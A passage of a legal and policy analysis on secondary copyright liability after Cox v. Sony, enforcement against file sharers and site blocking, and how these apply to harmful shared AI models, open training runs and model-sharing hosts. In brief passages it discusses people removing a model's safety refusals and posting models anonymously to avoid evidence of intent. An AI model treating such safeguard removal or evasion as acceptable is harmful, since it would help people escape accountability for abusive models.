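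On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can show this intent only by proving that the provider induced infringement by actively encouraging it, or that the service is "tailored to infringement", meaning that it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Knowledge of infringement is not enough, even if the provider does too little to prevent it. Cox was not liable because it had discouraged infringement and internet access has many lawful uses.

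Sony had also relied on the safe harbor in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which protects providers that close the accounts of repeat infringers. It argued that Congress would not have offered this protection unless providers that kept serving repeat infringers were liable. Thomas answered that the act creates only defenses, and that if a provider denies infringing, the act expressly forbids courts from counting its failure to qualify for the safe harbor against it.

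Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the outcome but not the reasoning. She pointed out that *Grokster* left room for other traditional grounds of liability, such as aiding and abetting. Aiding and abetting requires an intent to help, which a court can sometimes infer from what the helper knew. For example, someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a third person, may be liable even if they didn't want anyone to be shot.

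Cox would have won under this test too. The notices identified a connection but not the person using it, who might be a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password. Sotomayor relied on *Taamneh* and on a 2025 case in which Mexico sued US gun makers over weapons that reached drug cartels. Mexico lost because it could not identify specific illegal sales the makers had assisted. Sotomayor warned that under the majority's rule, a provider could knowingly sell a connection, without liability, to a company whose website hosts nothing but pirated works.

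Several copyright scholars share Sotomayor's doubts. *Getting Online Copyright Right* (Cotropia and Gibson, 2026) says the majority misdescribes precedent and "mangles the ordinary meaning of 'intent'". *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) notes that the Court apparently abandoned the test of knowledge plus material contribution, which appeals courts had used for over 50 years. The contributory claim against Napster rested on that test, so a new Napster could defeat such a claim unless its own words or actions encouraged infringement. The vicarious claim would remain, because the Court declined to review that part of the *Cox* case. A company that keeps a searchable index, can close accounts and earns more as piracy grows could therefore still be vicariously liable.

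### Lawful technology and the right holders' reply

The best-known argument against broad liability is Justice Stephen Breyer's concurrence in *Grokster*, which two colleagues joined. Breyer valued the Betamax rule because it lets inventors know in advance that they may sell a product with real lawful uses. He argued that a stricter rule would expose them to long trials over their business plans and whether they could have filtered out infringing material, with damages of up to $30,000 per work if they lost. He noted that about 10% of the files on Grokster's network were apparently lawful, close to the 9% or so of Betamax recordings that copyright owners had accepted, and he expected the lawful share to grow.

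Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, also joined by two colleagues, was not persuaded, because much of the evidence of lawful use consisted of anecdotes, some of them secondhand. She added that even a large number of lawful copies could be a tiny share of the total.

A stricter rule might have prevented inventions such as the video recorder, though nobody can count how many. *Peer-to-Peer and Indirect Liability*, a page Wendy Seltzer wrote for a law course, argues that the Betamax ruling opened the way for the video rental business, which gave the public more chances to see films. The studios had tried to stop the video recorder, but it later created a new market for their work. Broad liability can also hurt people who didn't infringe. According to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), Cox argued that it would have to disconnect whole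 households, businesses and institutions because of one user's actions. AIPLA, an association of intellectual property lawyers, had nevertheless asked the Court to keep the older test.

Right holders reply that narrow liability leaves them only individual users to sue, and there are too many. The justices have largely accepted the factual part of this argument. Souter wrote that when millions of people share a product, a claim against its distributor may be "the only practical alternative". Thomas conceded that suing individuals "does little to stem the tide", but did not think this justified a wider rule. Right holders can still sue inducers and services that profit from infringement they could stop, and in some countries they can have websites blocked. They may lose more if internet providers stop cooperating voluntarily. Cox's lawyer admitted to the justices that the safe harbor would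 no longer help providers like Cox, which leaves them little legal reason to keep warning or suspending subscribers. Congress could restore that reason by writing a standard for contributory infringement into the Copyright Act, as it has for patents.

### Beyond copyright

The Congressional Research Service expects *Cox* to make it harder to sue AI companies whose users generate infringing material. Magnani predicts "profound implications" for these companies in *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox*, an article from the law firm Arnold & Porter. Both predictions concern copyright, and whether the rule will spread to other fields is unsettled. Cotropia and Gibson see possible uncertainty even across the rest of intellectual property law.

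Thomas relied partly on the absence of a secondary liability provision in the Copyright Act, and this reasoning does not carry over to statutes that expressly punish helpers. In a case about fraud or violence, a court would more likely apply the ordinary rules on aiding and abetting, as the Supreme Court did in the cases against Twitter and the gun makers. Those rules are also hard to satisfy, but they leave courts more room than *Cox* does to infer intent from very specific knowledge.

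### A training protocol and an advertised fine-tune

Suppose the model in the shared fine-tune case harms copyright owners by reciting whole novels on request. A user who has it write out a novel without permission probably infringes directly, and the copyright owner can then ask who else is secondarily liable. If nobody ever asks the model for a novel, there is no secondary liability for such copying. Likewise, someone who posts a model suited to bank fraud has not aided a fraud until another person attempts one, although a separate statute might prohibit the posting itself.

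The developers of the general fine-tuning software are in much the same position as the makers of the Betamax. Their program adapts models for hospitals and schools as well as for pirates, so the Betamax rule protects them even if they know that pirates use it, fix bugs and answer routine technical questions. The publisher of the original weights has the same defense unless it promoted the model as a way to copy books.

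The poster's legal position depends on how they presented the model. If they named it after a novelist and promised readers free copies of that novelist's books, they induced the infringement under *Grokster*. The kinds of evidence in that case have close counterparts in how people present models.

| Kind of evidence | In *Grokster* | In the shared fine-tune case |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Grokster" apparently derived from "Napster" | A model named after the novelist |
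| Marketing | Advertisements aimed at Napster's users | A description that promises free novels, with sample chapters |
| Help to users | Replies to people who asked about playing copyrighted films | Suggested prompts that make the model recite a chapter |
| Private messages | Plans to win over Napster's users | Chats in which the poster explains why they made the model |
| Safeguards | No attempt to filter (not enough alone) | Removal of the publisher's safeguards |
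| Income | More advertising money as use grew (not enough alone) | More donations as downloads grow |

Removing a safeguard is stronger evidence of intent than failing to build one, because it takes deliberate work. But people also remove refusals to get a model to write violent fiction or test security, so a court would want to know what else whoever posted the model said and did. The choice of training data could also be evidence of intent, especially if it consisted of one writer's books. Investigators would probably need the poster's records to prove what the data was.

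A careful poster could avoid most of this evidence by uploading the same file under a meaningless name with no description. The copyright owner would then have to show that the model is tailored to infringement, which is difficult because a fine-tuned model usually keeps the general abilities of the original. A small add-on file made by low-rank adaptation might be easier to challenge in court if all it does is make a model recite one writer's books. Such a file is similar to a descrambler, which Breyer thought the Betamax rule would not protect even if someone could in theory find a lawful use for it.

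Inducement law regulates how people promote a model more than what the model can do. It might discourage open advertising of harmful models, making them harder for casual users to find. It would do little about copies already in circulation, because someone who reposts the file without the original description is liable for inducement only if there is evidence of their own intent.

### Who copies in a training run

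During the run, the startup in the open training-run case resembles Napster more than Grokster, because it assigns the data, tests what participants submit and can refuse their work. If the data includes pirated books, participants' machines copy the books to train on them, and each copy may be a direct infringement. A court would first have to decide whether the copying is fair use. If it is not, the startup cannot rely on the Betamax rule, because it told people what to copy and arranged for them to earn tokens for doing so, rather than merely selling a product with lawful uses.

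The startup could also be vicariously liable, since it can stop the copying. The books' copyright owner would have to prove that the startup profited directly from the copying, which *Cox* shows can be hard when customers pay a flat fee. If the startup earns money because the network's token rises in value, it could argue that the books made no identifiable contribution to that rise. The link between the copying and the profit would be closer if the startup advertised the quality of its book collection to attract participants or investors.

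Participants could also be liable, because direct infringement does not require knowledge. They might be worth suing individually, since they are few and all have expensive chips, whereas Napster had millions of users with little money. The storage company is better protected than either because it supplies a general service, as Cox does. After the 2026 ruling, a notice that pirated books are passing through its servers would not by itself make it a contributory infringer.

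If the startup dissolves and token holders choose the data, a vote to add a known pirate library would be evidence of intent against those who voted for it. Once the weights are public, nobody can supervise their use, so the vicarious claim over later infringements largely fails, as it did against Grokster in the lower courts. The startup would then be liable for what users do with the model only if it had encouraged them. If the authority's concern during the training run is only that the finished model will be dangerous, the startup cannot yet be secondarily liable, because no user has committed a wrong.

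## Lawsuits against users, warning schemes and site blocking

When copyright owners cannot successfully sue the operator of a file-sharing network, because there is no operator or because rulings such as *Cox* protect it, they can still act against the network's users. They have sued users directly, lobbied for agencies that warn users before punishing them, and obtained orders requiring internet providers to block pirate sites. Lawsuits and warnings start from a user's IP address, the number that tells other computers where to send data. A blocking order starts from a website's IP address or domain name. Economists have studied several of these measures by comparing affected countries or users with less affected ones, and have mostly found modest or short-lived effects.

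### Suing users in bulk

In September 2003 the large US record companies began suing people who shared music. Their investigators joined a network like any other user, found someone offering songs, downloaded a few and noted the IP address and the time. At first the companies demanded names directly from internet providers, but that December an appeals court ruled that the law did not let them demand names this way from providers that only carry traffic. The companies then sued unnamed "John Does" and asked judges for subpoenas ordering the providers to identify the subscriber behind each address. Once they had a name, they offered to settle, usually for a few thousand dollars.

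The companies had pursued about 35,000 people when they ended the campaign in 2008. Very few cases reached a jury. Jammie Thomas-Rasset of Minnesota refused to settle, and in 2007 a jury ordered her to pay $222,000 for 24 songs. Two retrials produced awards of $1.92 million and $1.5 million before an appeals court restored the original sum in 2012. Another jury ordered Joel Tenenbaum, a graduate student, to pay $675,000 for 30 songs. The judge cut the award to a tenth of that, but an appeals court upheld the full amount in 2013. Even the legal minimum of $750 per work would have come to $18,000 in Thomas-Rasset's case, so an innocent person also had good reason to settle.

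An IP address leads only to the person who pays for the connection, and sometimes the record companies identified the wrong subscriber. In 2003 they dropped a suit accusing Sarah Ward, a 66-year-old sculptor, of sharing rap songs, because her Apple computer could not run the file-sharing program.

The lawsuits did reduce file sharing. A 2006 study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that users shared fewer infringing files after the industry's threats, but that most of the music remained available. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020), which summarizes that study, adds that action against users is expensive and often causes bad publicity. This helps explain why the industry turned to blocking websites.

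Bulk lawsuits continue, mainly over pornography. Strike 3 Holdings, which owns the rights to adult films, files thousands a year against unnamed subscribers, some of whom may pay to keep their names out of public court records. Some lawyers have exploited the fear of being named. John Steele and Paul Hansmeier, who went to prison in 2019, uploaded pornographic films themselves so they could demand money from people who downloaded them.

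Judges disagree about how much an IP address proves. In *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales* (2018), the Ninth Circuit threw out a claim against a man who ran a care home where residents and visitors could use the internet connection, holding that being the subscriber is not enough to support an infringement claim. Copyright owners reply that they cannot investigate further until they have a name. An appeals court in Washington, D.C., accepted this argument in 2020 and let Strike 3 seek a subscriber's identity.

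### Warnings in France and a disclosure law in Sweden

France tried to reach far more users, with milder consequences for each. Its 2009 law is known as HADOPI, after the agency it created. Right holders report IP addresses to the agency, which obtains the subscribers' names from internet providers. It sends a first warning by email and a second by registered mail. After a third infringement within a year, the agency could refer the case to a criminal court, which could suspend the internet account for up to a month. Parliament required a court decision only after the Constitutional Council rejected the main part of an earlier version.

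*The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (Danaher, Smith and colleagues, 2014) tested whether the French law led people to buy more music. It compared weekly iTunes sales of the four largest record companies in France with their sales in Britain, Germany, Italy, Spain and Belgium from July 2008 to May 2011. French sales followed the same trend as the others until March 2009. After that, song sales in France were 22.5% higher, and album sales about 25% higher, than sales in the other countries predicted.

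Parliament's debate put the law in the news in March 2009, 18 months before the agency sent its first warning. By the end of the study, the agency had not sent anyone a third warning. If the law caused the rise in sales, people were responding to the prospect of enforcement and the publicity around it. Sales rose 30% for rap and hip hop, which are heavily pirated, and 7% for rarely pirated genres such as classical and jazz. This pattern supports the view that the law caused the rise, although the difference between genres was not statistically significant.

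The study measured only how far French sales departed from those in the other five countries, where sales were also growing quickly. That answers an objection from TorrentFreak (2012), a news site about file sharing, that French sales had grown faster before March 2009 than afterwards. A bigger problem is that France was the only country in the sample with the law, so anything else that happened there that spring could have contributed to the result. The record industry's international federation also paid Danaher to present the results and write a version for its internal use.

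The study estimated the extra revenue at €13.8 million a year, about 70% of which went to artists and labels. The agency cost about €12 million a year to run. The study notes that iTunes was only one outlet and that its figures leave out films. However, McKenzie's 2017 study of similar schemes in six countries found no increase in cinema revenue.

Sweden instead made it easier to sue by letting right holders request the personal details of suspected file sharers from April 2009. *Piracy and music sales* (Adermon and Liang, 2014) compared Sweden with Norway and Finland and found that internet traffic fell by 16% and music sales rose by 36% in the first six months. After that the effect almost disappeared, which Adermon and Liang attribute to weak enforcement. Swedish users apparently feared the law until they saw how rarely right holders used it. The French effect may also have faded toward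 the end of the study, but the data were too noisy to tell.

### Keeping address records on everyone

Many providers give the same IP address to different customers at different times, so a warning scheme works only if the providers keep records of who had which address. These records include people nobody suspects of anything. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and three other associations challenged the French decree that governs the agency's use of such data.

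On April 30, 2024, the EU Court of Justice ruled that providers may keep everyone's IP addresses, even to help fight minor offenses. The ruling requires providers to store the addresses separately from other data, so that nobody can easily combine them into a picture of a person's private life. It also requires an independent body to approve the third match between a subscriber's name and the works they allegedly shared, because repeated matches can reveal political opinions or sexual interests. EDRi's *Hadopi law (2009–2026)* (2026) calls the result disappointing because the court agreed to weaken its earlier case law.

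The associations did better in France, where the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, partly struck down the decree on April 30, 2026. According to Torregano's *The Council of State Overturns the « Graduated Response »* (2026), the court ordered the government to require separate storage and an independent check before a third match. La Quadrature du Net's *Hadopi (2009–2026)* (2026) says the ruling requires the government to repeal the decree's core provisions. But the European Audiovisual Observatory explains that Arcom, the agency that now runs the scheme, may still match names and works to send the first two warnings. These warnings are the cheapest part of the scheme, but people may take them less seriously if a third step rarely follows.

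### Closing or blocking one site, and blocking many

Closing a popular site that only links to pirated films may achieve little, because the films remain online elsewhere. In June 2011 police shut down kino.to, which had 79% of the German market for unlicensed video streaming. *Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) tracked the web browsing of 5,000 people each in Germany, France, Italy and Britain. Visits to pirate sites fell by only 4.5% in Germany compared with the other countries. Former kino.to users cut their piracy by 27%, but mostly moved to other pirate sites rather than licensed services. An earlier summary of the research by Aguiar and colleagues describes the decline as short-lived.

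News of the shutdown also encouraged piracy. People who had never used kino.to but clicked on articles about its closure increased their visits to pirate sites by about 35%, especially if the article named alternatives or suggested that viewers would face no legal consequences. Within six months, one older rival and one new site each had about a third of the market and 17 smaller sites shared the rest, so the police no longer had a single obvious target.

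Shutting down a site that stored the films themselves had a larger effect. After US authorities closed Megaupload in 2012, digital revenue from Hollywood films rose by 6.5% to 8.5%, according to a 2014 study by Danaher and Smith. The shutdown also removed the files that many link sites pointed to.

A blocking order makes a site harder to reach but leaves it and its files online. In Britain, film and music companies ask the High Court to order the main internet providers, which serve 98% of the market, to block their customers' access to a list of sites. The 2020 study by Danaher and colleagues compared heavy users of the blocked sites with light users, on the assumption that a block changes little for someone who rarely visited the site. The researchers had data on 24,620 individuals for the 2014 blocks, but only averages for ten groups of users for the earlier ones.

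| British block | Visits to the blocked sites | Effect on other pirate sites | Effect on paid legal services |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pirate Bay, May 2012 | Down 80–95% | More visits to other torrent sites | No lasting change |
| 19 sites, November 2013 | Down 80–90% | Fewer visits to file-storage sites, but no fall for torrent sites | Visits up 8% |
| 53 sites, November 2014 | Down 88% | Fewer visits | Visits up 7–12% |

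The researchers conclude that blocking works when it removes so many familiar sites that finding and learning to use another becomes a nuisance. A general fear of punishment is a less likely explanation, because it would probably have reduced visits to torrent sites in 2013 too, and those visits did not fall. The gain in legal viewing was small in absolute terms, with a person who had used the blocked sites watching something on a legal service about one extra time every four to six months. The study followed users for only three months after each block, so it could not show whether they later found new pirate sites. The film industry's main US association helps fund the university research program behind the study.

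Blocked sites often reappear under new names. French law therefore lets Arcom extend a judge's order to copies of a blocked site until the order expires, and ask search engines to stop listing them, according to a 2025 annex to an Assemblée nationale report. In the United States, Congress abandoned the Stop Online Piracy Act in 2012 after large websites took their pages offline in protest. In January 2025 Representative Zoe Lofgren proposed a narrower bill that would let courts order large providers to block foreign pirate sites. Quintais and Poort argue in *The Decline of Online Piracy* (2019) that markets have reduced infringement more than enforcement has.

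### Italy's 30-minute blocks

Football leagues say that court procedures are too slow, because a live match loses most of its value when it ends. Spain's LaLiga estimates that illegal streaming costs it about €200 million a year. To block streams faster, Italy launched a platform called Piracy Shield in February 2024. An approved right holder submits an IP address or domain name with evidence of an illegal stream, and internet providers must block it within 30 minutes. The right holder is responsible for the accuracy of the request, which neither the providers nor the communications regulator, AGCOM, checks first.

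Mistakes made at this speed can do widespread harm, because thousands of unrelated sites can share one IP address. Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues report in *90th Minute* that an early request blocked a Cloudflare address and made more than 40,000 websites unreachable from Italy. In October 2024, another request cut off Google Drive for several hours. At launch, the platform had no procedure for lifting a block. Site owners can now ask AGCOM to lift one, but AGCOM does not publish its blocklist, so many may not realize why they have lost their Italian visitors.

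The researchers worked from a leaked list, which they checked against lookup pages run by AGCOM and an internet provider. By June 2025, right holders had blocked 10,918 IP addresses and more than 42,000 domain names. Nearly 99% of the addresses were still blocked, although pirates often rent an address only briefly, and whoever rents it next is then blocked too. Hundreds of lawful sites were affected, and the true number is probably higher, since the researchers could not see every website on a blocked address. Techdirt's *Italy's Piracy Shield Is Just As Big A Disaster As Everyone Predicted* mentions the sites of a car mechanic, an accountant and a nunnery.

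There is little evidence that Piracy Shield works. TorrentFreak's *Piracy Shield May Reduce Illegal Sports Streaming, Traffic Analysis Suggests* (2024) describes an early Italian study that suggested illegal viewing had fallen. TorrentFreak's *'Piracy Shield' Fails to Convert Pirates to Paying Subscribers, Data Suggest* reports no sign that viewers switched to paid subscriptions. Both could be right if some viewers stopped watching.

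The authorities have expanded the system anyway, extending it to films and television series in 2025. Zazoom's *Piracy Shield come è cambiata la lotta alla pirateria online in Italia* (2026) reports more than 121,000 domain blocks and 20,000 IP blocks by October 2026. AGCOM fined Cloudflare €14 million, and a court in Rome upheld the fine in July. In a statement carried by Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Piracy Shield*, Cloudflare said it would appeal and objected that private parties can block lawful content without meaningful checks.

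In Spain, LaLiga and the telecoms company Telefónica obtained a court order against pirated streams, and providers enforcing it also blocked lawful sites on shared Cloudflare addresses. In *Piracy shield*, a series of Techdirt posts, Masnick and Moody criticize the Spanish blocks for a lack of oversight and accountability. In France, Arcom verified each request and blocks expired after a set time. Sommese and colleagues think this is why few people complained, but France has since passed a bill that allows immediate blocking. In *An Italian case study* (APNIC, 2025), the same researchers recommend that Italy block domain names before IP addresses, set time limits on blocks and report publicly on what it blocks. These changes would prevent much of the damage, though they might give pirates some extra time.

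### People who download a model once

In the shared fine-tune case, an authority would struggle to find the downloaders. Investigators cannot join a download from a sharing site as they can join a file-sharing network. Only the site and the companies that carry the traffic can see the connection, and encryption prevents those companies from seeing which file was downloaded. An authority would need to request the site's logs before the site deleted them. Tracing is easier if people share the model over BitTorrent, as they did with Meta's first Llama model after it leaked in 2023.

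Film pirates return for new films, and each download is another chance to detect them. Someone who wants a harmful model needs to download it only once and can then use it offline for years, so a scheme like HADOPI, which requires three detections within a year, would hardly ever get past the first warning. Downloading a model that its publisher licensed for anyone to use and change is also usually lawful, whereas downloading a pirated song breaks copyright law. A government would generally need a law against having the model before it could warn or sue downloaders.

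A court can order blocking without knowing the downloaders' names, but the site hosting the shared fine-tune probably hosts a great many other models too. Because of encryption, an internet provider normally cannot block a single page, so an order would cut off the whole site, as happened on a smaller scale in the Google Drive incident. Where the law requires removal, the site's operator can take down just the one model. Blocking is better suited to small sites devoted to harmful models. The British results suggest that a court should block many of these sites at once, and the kino.to results suggest that publicity about a banned model could lead new users to look for it.

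Whether making access harder would help depends on who does the harm. Film companies benefit if a tenth of pirates give up. If a model can really help someone build a biological weapon, one determined user may be enough to cause a disaster, and that user is the least likely to be stopped by a blocked website. Making access harder is more useful against harms caused by many casual users, such as fake sexual images of classmates. Many teenagers who would use a well-known site on impulse will not search for an obscure one or learn to run a model at home. But the British blocks worked partly because Netflix offered much of what the pirates wanted. People who want a model to do something that lawful services refuse to do have no such substitute, so more of them may keep looking.

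Blocking can also delay the spread of copies in the first hours after an upload, but only if the order comes as fast as Italy's. An order that fast would carry the same risk of blocking lawful sites.

### People who contribute to a live training run

Contributors to an open training run are much easier to trace. In a run like Covenant-72B, a participant uploads work about 68 times a day, for weeks or months, to storage accounts at a single company. The blockchain publicly records how many tokens each ID earned, and exchanges that convert tokens to dollars usually check their customers' identities. A participant can hide an IP address with a VPN, a service that relays traffic through another computer, but buying or renting the chips still leaves records.

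As with downloaders, identifying the participants achieves little unless they have broken a law. If the training used pirated books, the copyright owners could sue the participants as John Does and subpoena the storage company for their identities.

Where the law does prohibit the work, warnings might work better than they did against music fans. A business that owns or rents $300,000 worth of hardware can easily switch it to other paid work, and its owner is likely to take a registered letter seriously. Even a deterrent that fades after six months, as Sweden's did, could outlast a training run. But the startup could wait and try again, and newcomers from other countries could replace participants who leave a permissionless run.

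Blocking is a poor tool against the run because participants who can operate a cluster of data-center chips can also get around a provider's block. Blocking Cloudflare's shared addresses could also accidentally cut off unrelated sites, as happened in Italy. Closing the run's storage accounts, as sanctions could require, would be more effective. Once the startup publishes the weights, the people who download them are as hard to trace as those in the shared fine-tune case.

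## Liability of model-sharing sites and payment companies

The company that runs a model-sharing site can delete one harmful model and leave the lawful ones online. Lawyers call this company a host because it stores what users upload. Large hosts have offices, investors and login records, and they need payment companies to charge customers. Most of the rules for hosts fit models poorly because legislators wrote them with text, pictures and songs in mind. Since 2025, payment companies have done more than courts to change what model-sharing sites offer, while Britain and the European Union have passed laws against certain image generators themselves.

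### Four sets of rules

The most important US rule is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a lie about a neighbor, the neighbor can sue the user but not the site, even if the site ignored complaints. A site loses this protection for unlawful material it helped create. Another clause protects sites that remove material in good faith, so a site usually faces little legal risk whether it deletes a post or leaves it up.

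Section 230 does not limit federal criminal law or intellectual property law. Appeals courts disagree about whether "intellectual property" includes the right of publicity, a state-law right to control commercial use of one's name and face. In 2021 the Third Circuit let the television presenter Karen Hepp sue Facebook over an advertisement that used her photograph. The Ninth Circuit, which includes California, reads the intellectual property exception as covering only federal law, so Section 230 would have blocked her claim there. Courts would face the same question if someone sued a site for hosting a model that reproduces a real person's face.

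Under the safe harbor in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a host owes no damages for a user's infringing upload if it did not know of the infringement, does not profit directly from infringement it can control, removes the file promptly after a valid notice, and closes the accounts of repeat infringers. If the uploader sends a counter-notice, the host restores the file after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner sues. The safe harbor has mattered less since *Cox*, because ignoring notices no longer makes a company a contributory infringer.

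The Take It Down Act covers both real and AI-generated intimate images. IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* explains that the criminal part, which punishes people who knowingly publish such images without consent, took effect when the president signed it in May 2025. Since May 19, 2026, platforms must also give people a way to request removal, and must delete the image and known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. Each violation can cost a platform $53,088, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission enforces these duties and has opened a complaints website and sent warning letters, as Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act’s Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect* reports. The act gives uploaders no counter-notice process and sets no special penalty for false requests, so a platform that doubts a request has little reason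 to keep the image up.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 covers all illegal content. A host is liable only if it knows of specific illegal content and fails to act promptly. A notice counts as knowledge if a careful host could see from it, without detailed legal analysis, that the content is illegal. Governments may not require hosts to monitor everything they store. A host that removes content must give the uploader its reasons. All but the smallest platforms must also hear complaints. A user who is still dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute body, but its decisions do not bind the platform.

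| Rule | What triggers a duty to act | Deadline | How the uploader can object | Does it cover a model file? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 230 | Nothing, for most civil claims | None | No procedure | Yes, it probably protects the host |
| Copyright safe harbor | Notice or other knowledge of a specific infringement | Prompt removal | Counter-notice | Only if the file itself infringes |
| Take It Down Act | Valid request by or for the person shown | 48 hours | No procedure | No, only images |
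| DSA | Knowledge of specific illegal content | Prompt removal | Complaint to the platform, then a dispute body | Yes, if some law makes the model or its supply illegal |

### Content or tool

A moderator can check a picture by looking at it, but has to run a model file, which contains only numbers, to find out what it produces. It is therefore unclear whether the law should treat the file as content, like a photograph, or as a tool, like a camera.

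Section 230 protects hosts of "information", and courts have applied that word to software as well as posts. In 2022 a federal judge in California held that it protected Apple, Google and Facebook when they offered other companies' casino-style games, but not when they processed the players' payments. Section 230 did not protect Amazon in 2019 when an insurer sued over a headlamp that had caught fire, because the claim concerned the sale of a product. A downloadable model is more like an app-store game than a physical product, so a host would probably keep its protection for the download but could lose it for charging people to use the model.

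Under the Take It Down Act, a woman who finds a model that generates nude images of her can demand that the site delete any sample images on the model's page. She cannot use the act to remove the model, which can make thousands more, because the model is not itself an image. The DSA avoids this problem by defining illegal content as information that breaks the law "in itself or in relation to an activity". If a member state bans supplying a certain kind of model, the model file becomes illegal content when someone offers it.

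Some sites also run models for their visitors, so the company's own computers make the images. The two members of Congress who wrote Section 230 have said they did not mean it to cover the output of generative AI. Courts may disagree, but a site that sells images made on its own machines has a much weaker claim to be only a host.

A host with many thousands of models can be certain that some are abusive without knowing which. It can search names, descriptions and sample images, but a careful uploader will leave no clues there. It can also compare each new file's digital fingerprint with those of files it has already removed. This catches exact copies, but changing a single number in the weights changes the fingerprint.

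### Civitai, Hugging Face and models of real people

Civitai, a site for sharing image models, shows how much one host can matter. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, counted more than 34,000 models there tagged as depicting a "celebrity". Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times. Of the 100 most popular, 97 depicted identifiable women, one a man, and two mixed groups. Uploads were accelerating, with almost 2,400 new models in December 2024 alone. A small share of users had made many of the models.

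These numbers do not measure sexual images. A celebrity model is usually a small add-on file, made by low-rank adaptation, that teaches a general image model one person's face. To make a nude picture, a user combines it with another model that draws nudity. Neither file has to contain anything sexual about the person depicted, so it is hard for a host to say which one is harmful.

Civitai tightened its rules in 2025 after payment companies demanded it. It first banned several kinds of extreme content, stopped creators from earning money from depictions of real people, and made such depictions harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. These concessions did not satisfy its card processor. Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) told users they would soon not be able to use cards to start a membership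 or buy Buzz, the site's currency for generating images. The processor then left "without warning", a day earlier than announced.

That week Civitai banned all models of real people, whether they were used for harmless portraits or pornography. In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, it called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". It also cited new laws in the United States and Europe. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that a rival site, Tensor.Art, restricted pornographic and celebrity models that summer, also under pressure from payment processors.

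Civitai announced the ban before it had removed all the files, and users organized to save them. They uploaded over 5,000 to Hugging Face, a much larger site that researchers and companies use for AI models of every kind (404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*). That is roughly one in seven of the models the Oxford study had counted a few months earlier. The rest may survive on private disks, but casual users can no longer find them by searching for a name on Civitai.

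Hugging Face also lets users publish tools that run on its website. In July 2026 the European watchdog AI Forensics reported that seven of nine leading image tools there would undress a woman when given a plain prompt. Only 3% of tools had any moderation, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*. These tools are a more serious problem for a host than stored files, because visitors can use them without a powerful computer or any skill.

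Lawsuits and investigations have mostly concerned companies that make or run image generators. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 "nudification" sites in 2024, and by mid-2025 ten were offline or unreachable from California. *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (Huo, 2026) describes a claim against Stability AI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI by people who say others used the companies' tools to make sexual images of them as children. In January 2026, British and EU regulators opened investigations into X, Musk's social network, over sexual images that users made with its chatbot Grok. None of these actions tests whether a site is liable for storing a model that users run elsewhere.

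### Offences aimed at the generator

British lawmakers decided to make it a crime to have an AI model tuned to produce images of child abuse. Previously, only making or sharing the images was a crime. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet says that offenders train ordinary models on abuse images or on photographs of a particular child, and sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images online, discovered a page linking to models of 128 named victims.

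Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" for creating such images. "Thing" expressly includes information in electronic form, so for this offense it does not matter whether a model is content or a tool. People have a defense if they neither knew nor had reason to suspect what the file was. A host commits no offense by storing a user's file if it did not know what the file was at the time of upload and removes it promptly once it finds out. Parliament passed the act in April 2026, but the official text still lists section 72 as not in force.

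Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates a parallel offense for "nudification" tools, which has applied since June 29, 2026. It covers making and supplying but not possession, and the maximum sentence is three years. The jury must decide whether a reasonable person would consider that the defendant made or supplied the thing for use as a generator of intimate images. Defendants have a defense if they prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent its use without consent. Hosts have the same knowledge-based exemption as under the parallel offense. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), published in October, gives police guidance on the offense.

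The government says the child-abuse offense "will not criminalise AI developers". That is true of someone who releases a general image model, because a prosecutor must show that the person made or adapted the model for abuse images. The reasonable-person test for intimate images is less predictable. An add-on for generating images of a celebrity, with portraits as samples, would probably be lawful, but a court might decide otherwise if the uploader had listed the same file beside instructions for undressing the person.

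*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the EU's ban to the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. Since December 2, 2026, companies may not put on the market an AI system intended to make child abuse images or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented. The ban also covers a system with another purpose if it can foreseeably and reproducibly make such images without significant technical modification and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent them. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

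While the ban was still a proposal, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) warned that it could make open-source developers liable when strangers break their safeguards. The final text partly addresses this concern, since its preamble says that what counts as a reasonable correction depends on how the provider released the system, and gives open-source releases as an example. Regulators should not expect a publisher of open weights to recall copies, because it can't. The publisher could still have to show that it cleaned the training data or trained the model to refuse before release.

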